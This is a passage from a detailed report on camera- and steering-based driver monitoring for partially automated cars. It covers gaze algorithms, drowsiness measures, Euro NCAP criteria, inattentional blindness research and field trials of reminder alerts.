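| 1.6 to 1.2 | Road | 0 | 3.0 | 0.3 |
| 1.2 to 0.2 | Screen | 1.0 | 4.0 | 0 (empty at 0.9) |
| 0.2 to 0 | Road | 0 | 4.0 | 0.1 |

AttenD would have classified the driver as distracted 2.3 seconds before impact. A buffer that refilled twice as fast would only have delayed this to 2.0 seconds before impact. The assumption of a full buffer favors the driver, because the long look away that set off Ford's second chime would have emptied it, and he would have needed to look at the road for 2.1 seconds to refill it.

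A warning at 2.3 seconds might still have come too late. If he had needed two seconds to respond, as drivers did after longer glances in the Horrey and Wickens study, he would have had 0.3 seconds left to brake or swerve. The earlier look matters more because he still had time to respond. AttenD would have warned him two seconds into it, about 11 seconds before impact, when the Honda had only just come into view. Ford's chime came three seconds later and still left him eight seconds. He must have looked at the road to end that alert, but by five seconds before impact he was looking at the screen again. AttenD's main advantage in this case is that it would have kept warning him.

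AttenD's strict rules produce frequent warnings. Each look at the road has to be slightly longer than the look away before it, or the buffer will run down over time. Apart from the free second for mirrors and the speedometer, drivers have to spend more than half their time watching the road. Kircher and colleagues tested the algorithm on seven people, who drove a Saab for about ten days with the warnings switched off and then for three weeks with a vibrating seat. The software registered an average of 564 warnings per person, including the silent ones, over an average of 4,350 kilometers, or about one every eight kilometers of normal driving. The number varied greatly between drivers.

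The study doesn't show how many of those warnings were right. Percent road center and AttenD mostly agreed. The share of gaze on the road was lowest at about the moment the buffer ran out, and it was already down to about 40 percent ten seconds earlier. But both algorithms use the same gaze data, so their agreement doesn't show that either is right, and Kircher and colleagues note that researchers have no accepted standard of true distraction for judging them. They suggest comparing the algorithms with the judgment of people who can also see the traffic.

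Later versions are meant to fit the buffer to the situation. *Towards a Context-Dependent Multi-Buffer Driver Distraction Detection Algorithm* replaces the single buffer with several. For example, one buffer could run low because the driver hasn't checked a mirror before a merge, while another stays high enough because the driver has been watching the road ahead. *Exploratory Development of Algorithms for Determining Driver Attention Status* describes four buffer algorithms developed from video of 24 drivers. The best one treated each glance location separately and took the car's speed into account. BlueCruise, by contrast, kept the same five-second limit in the Philadelphia work zone.

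### Which looks count

All these rules depend on how the software classifies each look. Ford counted only looks at the windshield as attentive, so it treated a long check of a side mirror the same as a long look at the center screen. AttenD doesn't count the first second of a look at a mirror against the driver. In 2023 Euro NCAP gave points for warning drivers about long looks at mirrors and instruments, but in 2026 it gives points for responding to those looks only if the car makes its safety systems more sensitive. Seeing Machines points out that setting different limits for different places the driver looks requires more accurate tracking.

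Euro NCAP also varies how the driver looks away in its tests. In an "owl" glance, the driver turns their head toward the target, while in a "lizard" glance they move mainly their eyes. A system that tracks only the head can pass the owl tests but will miss the lizard glances. In some tests, the driver leans over to reach into the passenger footwell.

The San Antonio driver probably shifted his gaze mostly by moving his eyes rather than his head. The camera saved one picture of him, two seconds before impact, when the gaze record shows him looking at the screen. His head was against or near the headrest, facing forward and turned slightly to the right. When eye tracking fails, AttenD falls back on head direction and counts a driver as attentive if the nose points within a 90-degree circle ahead and no more than 22.5 degrees down. Based on that picture, the fallback would very likely have classified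 him as attentive.

### Eyelids and sleepiness

In the same picture, the driver's left eye appears closed and his right eye partly open, but the NTSB found no evidence of fatigue. A blink or a downward glance, which lowers the upper eyelid, can look like drowsiness in a single image, so software that checks for sleepiness needs to track the eyelids over time.

The best-known measure is PERCLOS, short for "percentage of eyelid closure." It is the share of time, usually over a minute or more, in which the eyes are at least 80 percent closed:

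PERCLOS = time with eyes at least 80 percent closed / total time × 100

PERCLOS is the percentage of time that a driver's eyes are mostly closed. If a driver blinks 15 times in a minute and each blink keeps the eyes mostly closed for 0.15 seconds, the total is 2.25 seconds, or a PERCLOS of just under 4 percent. If the driver's eyes also droop shut three times in that minute for two seconds each, PERCLOS rises to almost 14 percent. The slow closures that come with sleepiness therefore raise PERCLOS much more than ordinary blinks do.

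The software must account for how far each driver's eyes normally open. Euro NCAP requires systems to work for people whose eyelids are between 6 and 12 mm apart when they are awake and attentive. When the eyes are 80 percent closed, the gap is 1.2 mm for a driver with a 6 mm opening and 2.4 mm for one with a 12 mm opening. If the software used 2.4 mm for everyone, it would count the eyes of the driver with the 6 mm opening as shut when they were only 60 percent closed.

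PERCLOS builds up too slowly to catch someone who falls asleep suddenly, so designers also time single closures. Euro NCAP counts a closure of one to two seconds as a microsleep and three seconds or more as sleep. In three seconds, a car at 75 mph travels about 100 meters. After six seconds of closure, a car may treat the driver as unresponsive. For gradual drowsiness, Euro NCAP requires a system to detect when a driver would score above 7 on the Karolinska Sleepiness Scale, on which people rate their own sleepiness from 1 to 9, or reach an equivalent level on another measure. The system doesn't have to use PERCLOS to do this.

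The Mach-E's driver camera wasn't designed to detect drowsiness. Ford had a separate feature for that, which looked for variations in steering. It worked only while the driver was steering by hand, not when BlueCruise was engaged.

### From a message to a stopped car

Once the software decides that a driver is distracted, the car has to do something about it. BlueCruise escalated in steps:

1. After five seconds of looking away, it showed a message on the instrument display. It added a chime unless the driver was already looking at that display.
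2. If the driver was looking at the display and didn't look up, the chime followed three seconds later.
3. If the driver still didn't look at the road, the car sounded a continuous alert and added vibration.
4. As a last resort, it braked to about 6 mph, or to a complete stop if it couldn't detect the lane lines.

The first steps are meant for a driver who is looking elsewhere, and the later ones allow for a driver who can't respond. Euro NCAP makes this distinction earlier, letting a car classify drivers as unresponsive if they haven't looked back at the road within three seconds of a distraction warning. A more urgent warning follows, and within five seconds of its start the car must begin an emergency maneuver that brings it to a safe stop or below 10 km/h. The maneuver could begin as late as 11 or 12 seconds after the driver first looks away, when a car going 75 mph would have traveled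 about 400 meters. Euro NCAP also wants sleep warnings to sound more urgent than distraction warnings.

Euro NCAP allows carmakers to let drivers acknowledge the first distraction warning and silence the rest until the next journey, provided the car also adjusts its safety systems to the driver's state. Those systems keep their extra sensitivity after the warnings are silenced, but nothing then prompts the driver to look up.

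Ford's sequence also started over whenever the driver looked back at the road. Both of the San Antonio driver's chimes, 21 seconds apart, were therefore first-stage alerts. The NTSB has asked Ford to time its first and later alerts so that drivers spend as little time as possible looking away. One way would be to count long looks away, so that a second one within a minute brings a stronger alert sooner. That might have made a difference to this driver. Earlier in the trip, the car had twice alerted him to put his hands on the wheel, and both times he did so within two seconds.

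## Does looking at something mean noticing it?

Whenever a driver looks at the road, Ford's timer resets, AttenD's buffer refills and percent road center goes up. Rules like these can measure attention only if drivers usually notice what they look at. But gaze is much better evidence that a driver has missed something than that they have noticed it. People have to look at or near most things to notice them, so a driver who hasn't looked toward a stopped car probably doesn't know it is there. A driver who has looked straight at the car can still fail to register it, or register it without realizing that they need to brake.

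### Eyes on the obstacle

The clearest evidence comes from *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018), in which 106 drivers supervised a Volvo XC90 on a Swedish test track. The researchers and the drivers all worked for Volvo Cars. For half an hour, the XC90 followed a robot-controlled lead car, mostly at 70 km/h, and steered and kept its distance very reliably. Then the lead car swerved around a filled garbage bag or an inflatable car, leaving the XC90's driver about three seconds to steer or brake.

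Thirty of the drivers got brief instructions and no reminders to pay attention, and their car braked for the obstacle by itself. All 30 looked away from the road for more than two seconds at some point, and 11 did so for more than eight. One gazed at the center of the steering wheel for 39.6 seconds, and another was asleep when the obstacle appeared. Only one driver began to steer before the car braked.

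The other 76 drivers had to avoid the obstacle themselves. They got a reminder if they looked away for more than 3.4 seconds at a stretch or for most of a longer period, and the reminders escalated if they didn't respond. Sixteen read a manual that stressed their duty to supervise. The remaining 60 had about half an hour of training, which explained that the car would not detect objects on the road, and half of this group also got reminders to keep their hands on the wheel.

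| Drivers | Instructions | Reminders | Hit the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Brief | None | Car braked by itself |
| 16 | Manual | Eyes on the road | 5 (31%) |
| 30 | Training | Eyes on the road | 7 (23%) |
| 30 | Training | Eyes on the road, hands on the wheel | 9 (30%) |

The reminders clearly made drivers look at the road more. Between 15 and 10 seconds before the obstacle, drivers with reminders looked ahead 93 percent of the time, compared with 76 percent for those without. But 21 of the 76 drivers, or 28 percent, still hit the obstacle with their eyes on it. The differences in crashes between the groups were small enough to be chance, so neither the training nor the hands-on rule clearly helped. Seven of the nine drivers who crashed under the hands-on rule had their hands on the wheel. The reminders may still have prevented some crashes, but the experiments can't show this, because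 the car braked for everyone who drove without them.

A faulty eye tracker can't explain the result either, because for the 16 drivers with the manual, a person in the back seat watched video of the driver's face and triggered the reminders. The five who crashed had looked at the road ahead throughout the last five seconds.

Most of the drivers who crashed said they had trusted the car or had realized too late that they had to act. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated their trust in the car to handle the situation at 6.2 on average, compared with 3.8 for those who avoided the obstacle. They gave these ratings afterwards, so those who crashed may have cited trust to excuse having done nothing. Victor and colleagues conclude that the drivers were paying attention but wrongly expected the car to deal with the obstacle.

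Some drivers may also have failed to notice the obstacle earlier, when it came briefly into view on a curve 14 seconds ahead before the lead car hid it again. Ten of the 21 drivers who crashed said they hadn't noticed it then, although they were looking toward it. But it was about 200 meters away or more, and a garbage bag is easy to miss at that distance.

The setting may have made drivers more passive than they would be on a public road. Two staff members were in the car, there was no other traffic, and some drivers said hitting the obstacle probably wouldn't have been dangerous. The experiments also had no group that drove manually, so they can't show how many people would have hit the obstacle without automation.

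*Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* (2026) compared the two kinds of driving in a simulator. Under Level 2, drivers began to steer or brake significantly later than in manual driving, and came closer to a collision. Yet the researchers found only one difference in how soon drivers first looked at a hazard, which they suspect was due to chance. A gaze record would therefore have revealed little of the delay.

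### The gorilla in the lung scan

Victor's drivers mostly knew something was in front of them, but people can also fail to notice something in plain view because their attention is elsewhere, which is called inattentional blindness. In the best-known demonstration, people count basketball passes in a video, and about half of them miss a person in a gorilla suit who walks through the game.

Trafton Drew, Melissa Võ and Jeremy Wolfe tested in 2013 whether experts are better at noticing unexpected things in their own field. They asked 24 radiologists to search five sets of lung scans for nodules, small growths that can be a sign of cancer, and inserted a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of the average nodule, into the last set. Twenty of the 24 didn't report seeing it, and eye tracking showed that 12 of those 20 had looked directly at it. A check that compared each radiologist's gaze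 with the gorilla's position would have flagged the eight who never looked there but passed the 12 who looked at it and didn't report it.

A gorilla is an unrealistic test for a radiologist, whose job is to find nodules. *Inattentional blindness in medicine*, a 2024 review, found five studies of the effect in radiology, some of which used unexpected findings that would matter to a patient, such as a large breast mass. According to the review, radiologists who have found one abnormality can also become less likely to notice another. A supervisor who has just spotted one hazard might likewise be more likely to miss a second.

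People seem to notice an unexpected object more often when it is relevant to their task. *The Dynamic and Fragile Nature of Eyewitness Memory Formation* describes an experiment by Pammer and others in which people looked at photographs of roads for 1.5 seconds and judged whether it was safe to drive there. Ten percent didn't report a child running toward the road, and more than half missed an adult or child standing close to it, even though their task was to look for hazards.

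Researchers usually measure inattentional blindness by asking people whether they noticed anything unusual, which may underestimate how much they saw. Nartker, Firestone and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, ran five experiments with about 25,000 people. In one, people judged which arm of a briefly displayed cross was longer, and on the fourth trial a red line appeared with the cross. About 29 percent said they hadn't noticed anything unusual. When the researchers then asked these people which side the line had been on, 63.6 percent got it right, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing.

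That is the score a group would get if about 27 percent of its members knew the answer and the rest guessed:

0.27 + 0.73 × 0.5 ≈ 0.64

Nartker and colleagues think it more likely that awareness comes in degrees, and they found that people tend to say no when they are unsure whether they noticed something. So the radiologists who didn't report the gorilla may have taken in something about it. But an impression too faint to report may not prompt a supervisor to brake when they have only seconds to act.

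Looking at something for longer doesn't necessarily make people notice it. *Now or never* (Wood and Simons, 2019) reports three experiments with more than 1,500 people, in which those who noticed an unexpected object did so soon after it appeared. Keeping the object in view two or three times as long barely changed how many people noticed it. A road hazard differs in that it grows larger as the car approaches, which helps. Requiring a longer look at the road before a timer resets gives drivers more time to see a hazard, but the extra time may not help much if a driver's mind stays on something else.

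### Staring ahead while thinking of something else

A driver on a hands-free call can keep both eyes on the road. In most studies, drivers busy with a mental task look straight ahead more than usual. *Driver Distraction Using Visual-Based Sensors and Algorithms*, a 2016 review, reports that they also look ahead for longer at a time, and look slightly less at the mirrors, the speedometer and the edges of the road. In a 2023 report for the UK's Department for Transport, *Driver Attentiveness to the Driving Task During ADAS Use*, Carsten, Perrier and Jamson call this pattern gaze funnelling.

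A likely explanation is that experienced drivers can keep a car in its lane with little thought but have to remember to check the mirrors and the speedometer, and a mental task competes for the memory they need to do so. In *Multitasking While Driving*, people looked at the speedometer less often as a memory task got harder, even though they had to keep to a particular speed. *Cognitive load influences oculomotor behavior in natural scenes* (2021) found a similar narrowing outside driving, with people looking at a smaller part of a picture when they had more to remember.

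Under most attention rules, a driver who stops checking the mirrors during a difficult phone call and looks only at the road ahead counts as attentive. The driver never triggers a single-glance timer, keeps AttenD's buffer full and scores higher on percent road center. Of the rules described so far, only Victor's upper limit of 92 percent on percent road center could detect the distraction.

The effect is less dependable than that limit implies. In *Gaze-Based Indicators of Driver Cognitive Distraction* (Halin, Deliège and colleagues, 2025), 29 people drove in a simulator while a voice read out sums such as 83 + 42. The sideways spread of their gaze, measured as a standard deviation, averaged between 6.6 and 7.3 degrees while they worked on a sum, depending on the traffic conditions, and 8.1 to 8.4 degrees between sums. The share of gaze on the road center was less than three percentage points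 higher during the sums, a difference that could have been due to chance.

Each sum took only about seven seconds, and drivers' gaze spread out again afterwards, perhaps because they were catching up on what they had neglected. Over whole drives, drivers directed 73.3 percent of their gaze at the road center with sums and 76.1 percent without them. Software that averaged over several minutes would therefore have found the opposite of gaze funnelling. A conversation with pauses might produce the same mixture of narrow and wide gaze.

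Adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead, narrowed gaze about as much as the sums did. The sideways spread of gaze fell from 8.7 to 7.3 degrees when it was on, and the share of gaze on the road center rose from 71.9 to 75.8 percent. Drivers chose when to switch it on, which may explain part of the difference. Still, a check that treated narrow gaze as a sign of distraction could instead detect that the driver was using automation.

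### Pupils, blinks and the wandering mind

Mind wandering is harder to detect than a phone call because no external event marks when it starts. Researchers can interrupt people and ask what they were thinking about, but the question ends the episode. Many therefore study memory tasks, which they can start and stop on schedule. A detector that works on memory tasks may not work on daydreaming, because daydreaming requires no effort.

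Carsten and colleagues write that mind wandering also produces gaze funnelling, and that the driver monitoring systems on sale in 2023 couldn't detect it. Carmakers told a European Commission working group the same about their technology. They had an incentive to be pessimistic, because the group was deciding what distraction warnings would have to detect.

Cameras can also measure pupil size and blinks. In *Multitasking While Driving*, pupils grew as the memory task got harder. But pupils also respond to light, which changes much more abruptly on a road than in a simulator. Blinks are less sensitive to brightness, and some studies have found that people blink more during a spoken memory task. However, blinks are infrequent, so a small increase takes a long time to distinguish from ordinary variation.

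Another option is to measure how evenly a driver spreads their gaze. One such measure is stationary gaze entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ × log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of gaze that falls in region i. A driver who gives the road ahead 70 percent of their gaze and three other regions 10 percent each has an entropy of 1.36 bits. If the road's share rises to 85 percent and the others fall to 5 percent each, entropy drops to 0.85 bits. Gaze transition entropy is a related measure of how hard it is to predict which region the driver will look at next.

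Bakhchina, Arutyunova and colleagues (2025), in *Discriminative Capabilities of Eye Gaze Measures for Cognitive Load Evaluation*, tested these measures on 685 people in a driving simulator, with and without a spoken memory task. Gaze measures were best at telling city driving from highway driving, with an average accuracy of 82 percent, and gaze transition entropy reached 95 percent. These figures show how well the measures identified the type of road, not how well they detected distraction. A questionnaire after each drive detected the added memory task with up to 81 percent accuracy, but a car would need that information during the drive. The researchers had also excluded 183 of the original 868 participants for poor gaze recordings or poor performance on the memory task, whereas a carmaker can't exclude customers whose eyes are hard to track.

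Video of the eyes has given better results for mental load itself. *Survey and Synthesis of State of the Art in Driver Monitoring* (2021) describes software by Lex Fridman and colleagues that sorts drivers into three levels of load from a six-second clip. In *Cognitive Load Estimation in the Wild* (2018), they reported 86 percent accuracy for 92 people driving on real roads, compared with 33 percent for guessing. If the software classified a clip every six seconds with that accuracy, it would still be wrong more than 80 times an hour. Combining results from successive clips would remove only the errors that don't persist from one clip to the next.

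For supervisors of a Level 2 car, it is more useful to know whether they will step in when the car fails. In *Out-of-the-loop crash prediction*, Tivesten, Victor and colleagues (2019) looked for warning signs in the full drives of 54 people from the test-track experiments. Drivers were more likely to crash if they looked at the road ahead too little, concentrated their gaze on the road center, or were slow to look up after a reminder. A driver can show both of the first two signs by looking away often and staring at a single point in between. An algorithm combining all three signs identified the drivers who crashed with what Tivesten and colleagues call very high performance. However, they developed it on these same drivers, so it might do worse on new ones. It also used half an hour of behavior, and a monitoring system may need to identify these drivers much sooner.

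### What looking away still shows

Defenders of gaze rules can accept all of this and still argue that a driver who isn't looking is in trouble. The test-track results support them. Among the 60 trained drivers, 38 percent of those who crashed had looked away at some point in the last five seconds, compared with 7 percent of those who didn't crash. These percentages correspond to the following numbers of drivers:

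| Gaze in the last five seconds | Crashed | Avoided the obstacle | Share who crashed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looked away at least once | 6 | 3 | 67% |
| Never looked away | 10 | 41 | 20% |

Without gaze data, a driver in this group has an estimated 27 percent chance of crashing. Learning that the driver looked away raises the estimate to 67 percent, while learning that their eyes stayed on the road lowers it only to 20 percent. The sample is small, and only nine drivers looked away, but the results show that a warning for looking away rests on good evidence, while the absence of a warning is weak evidence that the driver is ready to act.

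The table also shows that ten of the 16 drivers who crashed never looked away in the last five seconds, so even a gaze rule that counted every glance away would not have flagged them during that time.

### Comparing gaze with the hazards

Software could check which objects a driver looks at, not just whether the driver is watching the road, and warn about any detected hazard the driver hasn't looked at. It would warn a driver who stares straight ahead during a phone call and doesn't look at a pedestrian at the side of the road.

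A system that warned drivers about every relevant road user they didn't look at directly would probably bother many attentive drivers. Cao and colleagues cite a study on real roads by Stapel and others, in which drivers looked within 2 degrees of about 73 percent of the road users that mattered to them and 28 percent of those that didn't. The drivers may have seen some of the remaining relevant road users in peripheral vision, and others may have needed no response.

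The 2026 tests by Cao and colleagues and Deng and colleagues measured whether software could name the object at a person's gaze point, not whether the person had noticed it. Deng and colleagues suggest that a car could spare drivers needless alarms by leaving out a warning when the driver is already looking at the hazard, but they acknowledge that drivers can look at a hazard without perceiving it.

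Using gaze to withhold warnings is riskier than using it to add them. All 21 drivers who crashed on the Volvo test track had their eyes on the obstacle, so a system that withheld warnings from drivers who were looking at the hazard would have stayed silent when they most needed one. It would be safer to use gaze to add warnings or give them earlier, and never to cancel one for an imminent collision. The drawback is that some drivers would be warned about hazards they already knew about.

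The comparison also depends on the car detecting the hazard, and a Level 2 driver is there partly to catch what the car misses. In San Antonio, the Mach-E's emergency braking never identified the stopped Honda as a hazard, so a list of hazards from the same system would not have included it. For cases where the car detects something it can't identify, *Saliency-Based Attention Shifting* (Shleibik, Sinclair and Haring, 2025) proposes playing warning sounds and projecting a series of cues onto the windshield to lead the driver's eyes to it. The proposal is still a concept, with no prototype or tests on drivers. It builds on an earlier headset system that updated each marker once the user's gaze landed on it, an approach that would again treat looking as noticing.

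### Asking for a response

A system can require the supervisor to do something instead of inferring understanding from gaze. Railways have long done this with pedals and vigilance buttons. Under the British rules that Carsten and colleagues describe, the system sounds an alarm and then brakes if the driver does nothing for a set time or if it detects one continuous action, such as holding a pedal down. This keeps drivers from weighing the pedal down with a heavy bag, but they can still respond out of habit without paying attention.

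Carsten and colleagues argue against having Level 2 cars ask drivers to confirm that they are still attentive. They expect that frequent requests would annoy drivers, and that responding would take their eyes and attention off the road. Their objection is a prediction of how drivers would react, not the result of a trial. They see more use for prompts at Level 3, where the car could check that a driver is ready to take over.

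Asking the driver a question about the road would test more than asking them to press a button, because a driver can't say which lane is closed ahead out of habit. If the question and answer were spoken, the driver's eyes could stay on the road, but answering would still take mental effort. Halin and colleagues found that people's gaze narrowed while they worked on spoken sums, and a question from the car could narrow a driver's gaze just as a pedestrian stepped off the curb. Asking rarely would reduce that risk but leave longer gaps between checks, since each answer shows only what the driver understood at that moment.

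A driver may also answer correctly without realizing that they need to act. Many of the drivers who crashed on the test track could presumably have told a researcher that there was a garbage bag ahead. They needed to realize that the car wouldn't avoid it, and most had been told in training that the car didn't detect objects on the road. A useful question would have to test whether the driver expected to act.

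One of the Volvo experiments included something close to such a test. Fifteen minutes into the drive, the car slowly drifted into the next lane, and a driver who understood their role would have steered it back. Six of the 16 drivers did not, although the drift lasted 8 to 18 seconds. No carmaker could safely stage that fault in traffic, but a car can time how long drivers take to look up after an ordinary reminder. Tivesten and colleagues found that this response time was linked to crashing. Measuring it requires no extra question, but it doesn't cover drivers who never look away long enough to get a reminder.

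## Do alerts keep drivers attentive over weeks of use?

Drivers usually respond to an alert within a few seconds, and in an experiment on Volvo's test track, reminders made people look at the road more. But that experiment lasted half an hour, and people drive the same car for years and learn how it behaves. In the most detailed trial of reminders in ordinary driving, drivers let fewer alerts escalate over the month, but they also triggered more alerts and spent more time around those alerts on things unrelated to driving. Their car sensed only force on the steering wheel, so drivers may adapt differently to a system that tracks their eyes.

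### Glances with the automation on

In *The Effect of Partial Automation on Driver Attention*, Gaspar and Carney (2019) had ten people commute in a Tesla Model S for a week on a busy stretch of interstate, using Autopilot as much as they felt comfortable with. The drivers spent 74 percent of their glance time on the road ahead and 13 percent on the instrument panel. With Autopilot on, they took longer single glances and had a longer maximum total time looking away within a cluster of glances. Gaspar and Carney suggest that automation makes drivers more willing to take an occasional very long look away, which an average would hide. The study was funded by a research center belonging to Toyota, a competitor of Tesla.

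To find out when the change happens, Morando, Gershon and colleagues (2021), in *Visual attention and steering wheel control*, recorded 16 Tesla owners on free-flowing highways. As soon as the owners switched Autopilot on, their glances down and to the center of the dashboard increased above 18 percent, and the proportion of hands-free driving rose by 32 percent. Both stayed higher until the owners were about to switch Autopilot off. Tiredness or boredom should have reduced their attention gradually during the drive, so the owners seem to have had a separate way of driving with Autopilot.

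Automation can also change where drivers look without changing how hard they are thinking. Autoevolution describes a test in which people drove a 2022 Tesla Model 3 on Ontario's Highway 401 for about 80 minutes, either by hand or with partial automation. Their mental workload was the same, but they looked at the touchscreen more often and for longer with the automation on.

Other researchers found smaller effects. *A Bayesian reference model for visual time-sharing behaviour*, by Morando, Victor and Dozza, found that automation barely changed how drivers look back and forth between the road and something else. *A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers' Experiences and Behavior*, by Strayer, Cooper and colleagues (2023), combined an experiment, a survey and observation of ordinary driving. In the on-road part, people commuted for six to eight weeks in one of five Level 2 cars and drove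 without automation one day a week. Alerts became more frequent over time, but the only side activity that increased with automation was listening to the radio.

### Four weeks with Pilot Assist

*Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024) followed 29 people who each borrowed a 2017 Volvo S90 for four weeks. The car's Level 2 system, Pilot Assist, measured force on the steering wheel and alerted drivers to steer if they kept their hands off it for too long. The researchers coded video for visual-manual activities, such as handling a phone, eating, grooming and using the center screen. Volvo dealers updated the software twice during the study, so the researchers split the drivers into group A, who drove before the first update, group B, who drove between the two, and group C, who drove after both.

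The table shows the share of highway driving time that each group spent on these activities.

| Group | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 | Manual, weeks 1–2 | Manual, weeks 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (10 drivers) | 5.7% | 18.8% | 12.1% | 16.8% |
| B (10 drivers) | 7.4% | 24.7% | 12.8% | 9.6% |
| C (9 drivers) | 31.8% | 33.7% | 15.2% | 18.7% |

Groups A and B were at first less distracted with Pilot Assist than when driving manually, as if they were monitoring it. By the second half of the trial, they were more distracted when using it. Group C was distracted about a third of the time from the start.

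The increases in groups A and B are based on very little driving. The ten drivers in group B used Pilot Assist for a combined total of only about 36 minutes in the last two weeks, so the group's 24.7 percent amounts to about nine minutes. Nearly all of that was eating, grooming and similar tasks, and a few long periods of eating could account for it. The odds of a visual-manual activity with Pilot Assist roughly quadrupled in group B between the two halves, but the 95 percent confidence interval for the odds ratio is 1.2 to 15.8. In group A the odds roughly tripled, but the interval includes no change.

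Group C used Pilot Assist for almost 26 hours, several times as long as the other two groups together. In the first two weeks, its drivers' odds of doing a visual-manual activity were 2.25 times as high with Pilot Assist as in manual driving. The gap was smaller in the last two weeks and could have been due to chance. In the group with the most data, the extra distraction with automation therefore did not grow over the month.

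Group C also had the strongest alerts. The second update added an icon that turned from amber to red and tones that repeated and then pulsed. With Pilot Assist on, group C's drivers took both hands off the wheel for about four seconds at a time on average, compared with 11 seconds for group A late in its trial. Volvo's representatives told the researchers they would expect the updates to shorten these spells. But the alerts only prompted drivers to put their hands on the wheel, and group C still spent more time on phones and in-car controls than either of the other groups.

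These differences can't all be attributed to the alerts. Group B, which had the older alerts, almost never took both hands off the wheel. Group C did more highway driving, and its training emphasized the benefits of Pilot Assist, while the other groups heard more about its limits. Reagan said in IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* that the researchers couldn't say whether the software changes explained the differences.

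### A month of Autopilot reminders

Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024), in *Finding windows of opportunity*, studied Autopilot's reminders by lending 2020 Tesla Model 3s for a month to 14 people who had never used partial automation. The first reminder was silent. A text message and a flashing blue light on the center screen prompted the driver to apply a slight turning force to the wheel. If the driver didn't respond, the car added tones, then finally slowed down and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

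The drivers covered 12,161 miles with Autopilot on and triggered 3,858 alerts, about one every three miles. All but 72 ended at the silent first stage.

| Measure | Week 1 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|
| First-stage alerts per 1,000 miles | 262 | 331 |
| Escalated alerts per 1,000 miles | 4.2 | 1.5 |
| Average length of a first-stage alert | 3.5 s | 3.1 s |
| Time to put a hand on the wheel after an alert began | 2.8 s | 2.8 s |
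| Alerts that began with a hand already on the wheel | 80% | 43% |
| Lockouts | 9 | 1 |

The drivers learned to avoid the serious alerts but accepted more of the mild ones. Alerts were shorter on average by the fourth week, but the total alert time hardly changed. Multiplying the alert rates by the average lengths gives about 16 minutes per 1,000 miles in the first week and 17 in the fourth.

Drivers also went back sooner to what they had been doing. When they took both hands off the wheel after an alert ended, they did so about a second earlier in week four than in week one. Around first-stage alerts, the share of time with no hands on the wheel rose by 33 percentage points, and the share spent on activities unrelated to driving rose by nine points.

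The glance results are less clear. Around first-stage alerts, looks down or over the shoulder rose by nine percentage points, while looks at the center screen fell by eight. The time drivers spent looking at the road probably changed little, but where they looked the rest of the time did change. A look down at a phone is less useful than a look at the center screen, which displays the car's speed and alerts. A third of the first-stage alerts had no usable glance data, often because the driver wore sunglasses or the video was too dark.

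The first-stage alert, a silent message on the central display, drew drivers' eyes away from the road and to the screen. Drivers looked at the road 77 percent of the time in the ten seconds before the alert but only 56 percent of the time during it. A sound or a vibrating seat might avoid this problem.

One driver had 12 of the 16 lockouts. Three drivers tried to switch Autopilot back on after a lockout, and two of them did so at least once just two seconds later. The driver with 12 lockouts responded faster as the weeks went by, and Mueller and colleagues conclude that lockouts deter excessive misuse. One person's record is weak support for that conclusion, though the fall in lockouts is consistent with it.

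The trial can't show the reminders' overall effect. The researchers analyzed behavior only in the seconds around alerts, so they don't know whether drivers became more distracted over whole trips. They also had no comparison group driving without reminders, and the drivers were getting used to an unfamiliar car as well as to Autopilot.

### Better attention, or a satisfied monitor?

Drivers let fewer alerts escalate, perhaps because the reminders taught them to pay attention, or perhaps because they learned what the car would accept. Several of the usual measures can't distinguish between these explanations, because both predict quicker responses, fewer escalations and fewer lockouts.

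The number of first alerts is more useful. The rate rose by 26 percent, when it should have fallen if drivers were becoming more attentive. A fall would have been harder to interpret, since drivers who learned to nudge the wheel just before each alert was due would also have triggered fewer.

A driver who realizes after an alert that they weren't watching might keep watching for a while. Drivers who let go of the wheel sooner after alerts each week are more likely to have treated the alerts as interruptions.

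The best test of whether alerts keep drivers attentive is a behavior that the monitor doesn't measure. Autopilot measured steering force, so gaze and phone use could serve as independent evidence, and phone use and similar activities increased. Gaze can't serve as independent evidence when a camera monitors it, because drivers would be learning to look where the monitor requires. Researchers would need to measure something else, such as how quickly drivers correct a drifting car or react to a hazard. They could also use a detection response task, as the Ontario test did, in which drivers respond to a repeated signal and slow responses suggest that they are mentally busy.

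On this evidence, the Autopilot drivers mostly learned to satisfy the monitor. The Star's *Drivers more likely to be distracted while using partial automation tech* (2024) quotes IIHS president David Harkey, who attributed this to drivers learning from the car's alerts that "paying attention means nudging the steering wheel every few seconds." More than half of the first-stage alerts began when the driver already had a hand on the wheel but wasn't turning it enough for the sensor to detect. Drivers ended two-thirds of all alerts by nudging the wheel, sometimes with a knee, and another 14 percent by turning a scroll wheel that they could also use to control the center screen.

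The same results may also suggest that better rules could produce better behavior, since people learned the rules within about a week and then kept to them. Electronics360 quotes Mueller as calling escalating reminders very effective at changing what drivers do, while also calling for better safeguards. With a camera, even a driver who only wants to silence the alerts has to look at the road from time to time. The benefit depends on how long they have to look, and Ford's timer accepted a quick glance.

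Mueller and colleagues suggest that cars could warn earlier, escalate faster and consider how many alerts a driver has already triggered on that trip. They say these ideas need testing. Earlier alerts would shorten the time a driver can ignore the road without a warning, but they would also give attentive drivers more false alarms.

### Cameras compared with steering force

The American Automobile Association (AAA), a federation of motoring clubs, compared camera-based and steering-wheel-based monitoring in a road test, *Effectiveness of Driver Monitoring Systems* (2022). Four researchers drove four cars along a California toll road at 63 mph. A Cadillac Escalade with Super Cruise and a Subaru Forester had driver-facing infrared cameras, while a Hyundai Santa Fe and a Tesla Model 3 relied on the steering wheel. The Tesla had a cabin camera, but Autopilot didn't use it to monitor the driver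 at the time.

The researchers took their hands off the wheel and looked at a marker, either at the bottom of the steering wheel with their heads up or on the lower center console with their heads down. When the car gave an alert, they looked at the road and held the wheel for about five seconds, then started again. They did this for ten minutes at a time, by day and by night, while following a lead car. A colleague in the passenger seat watched the road.

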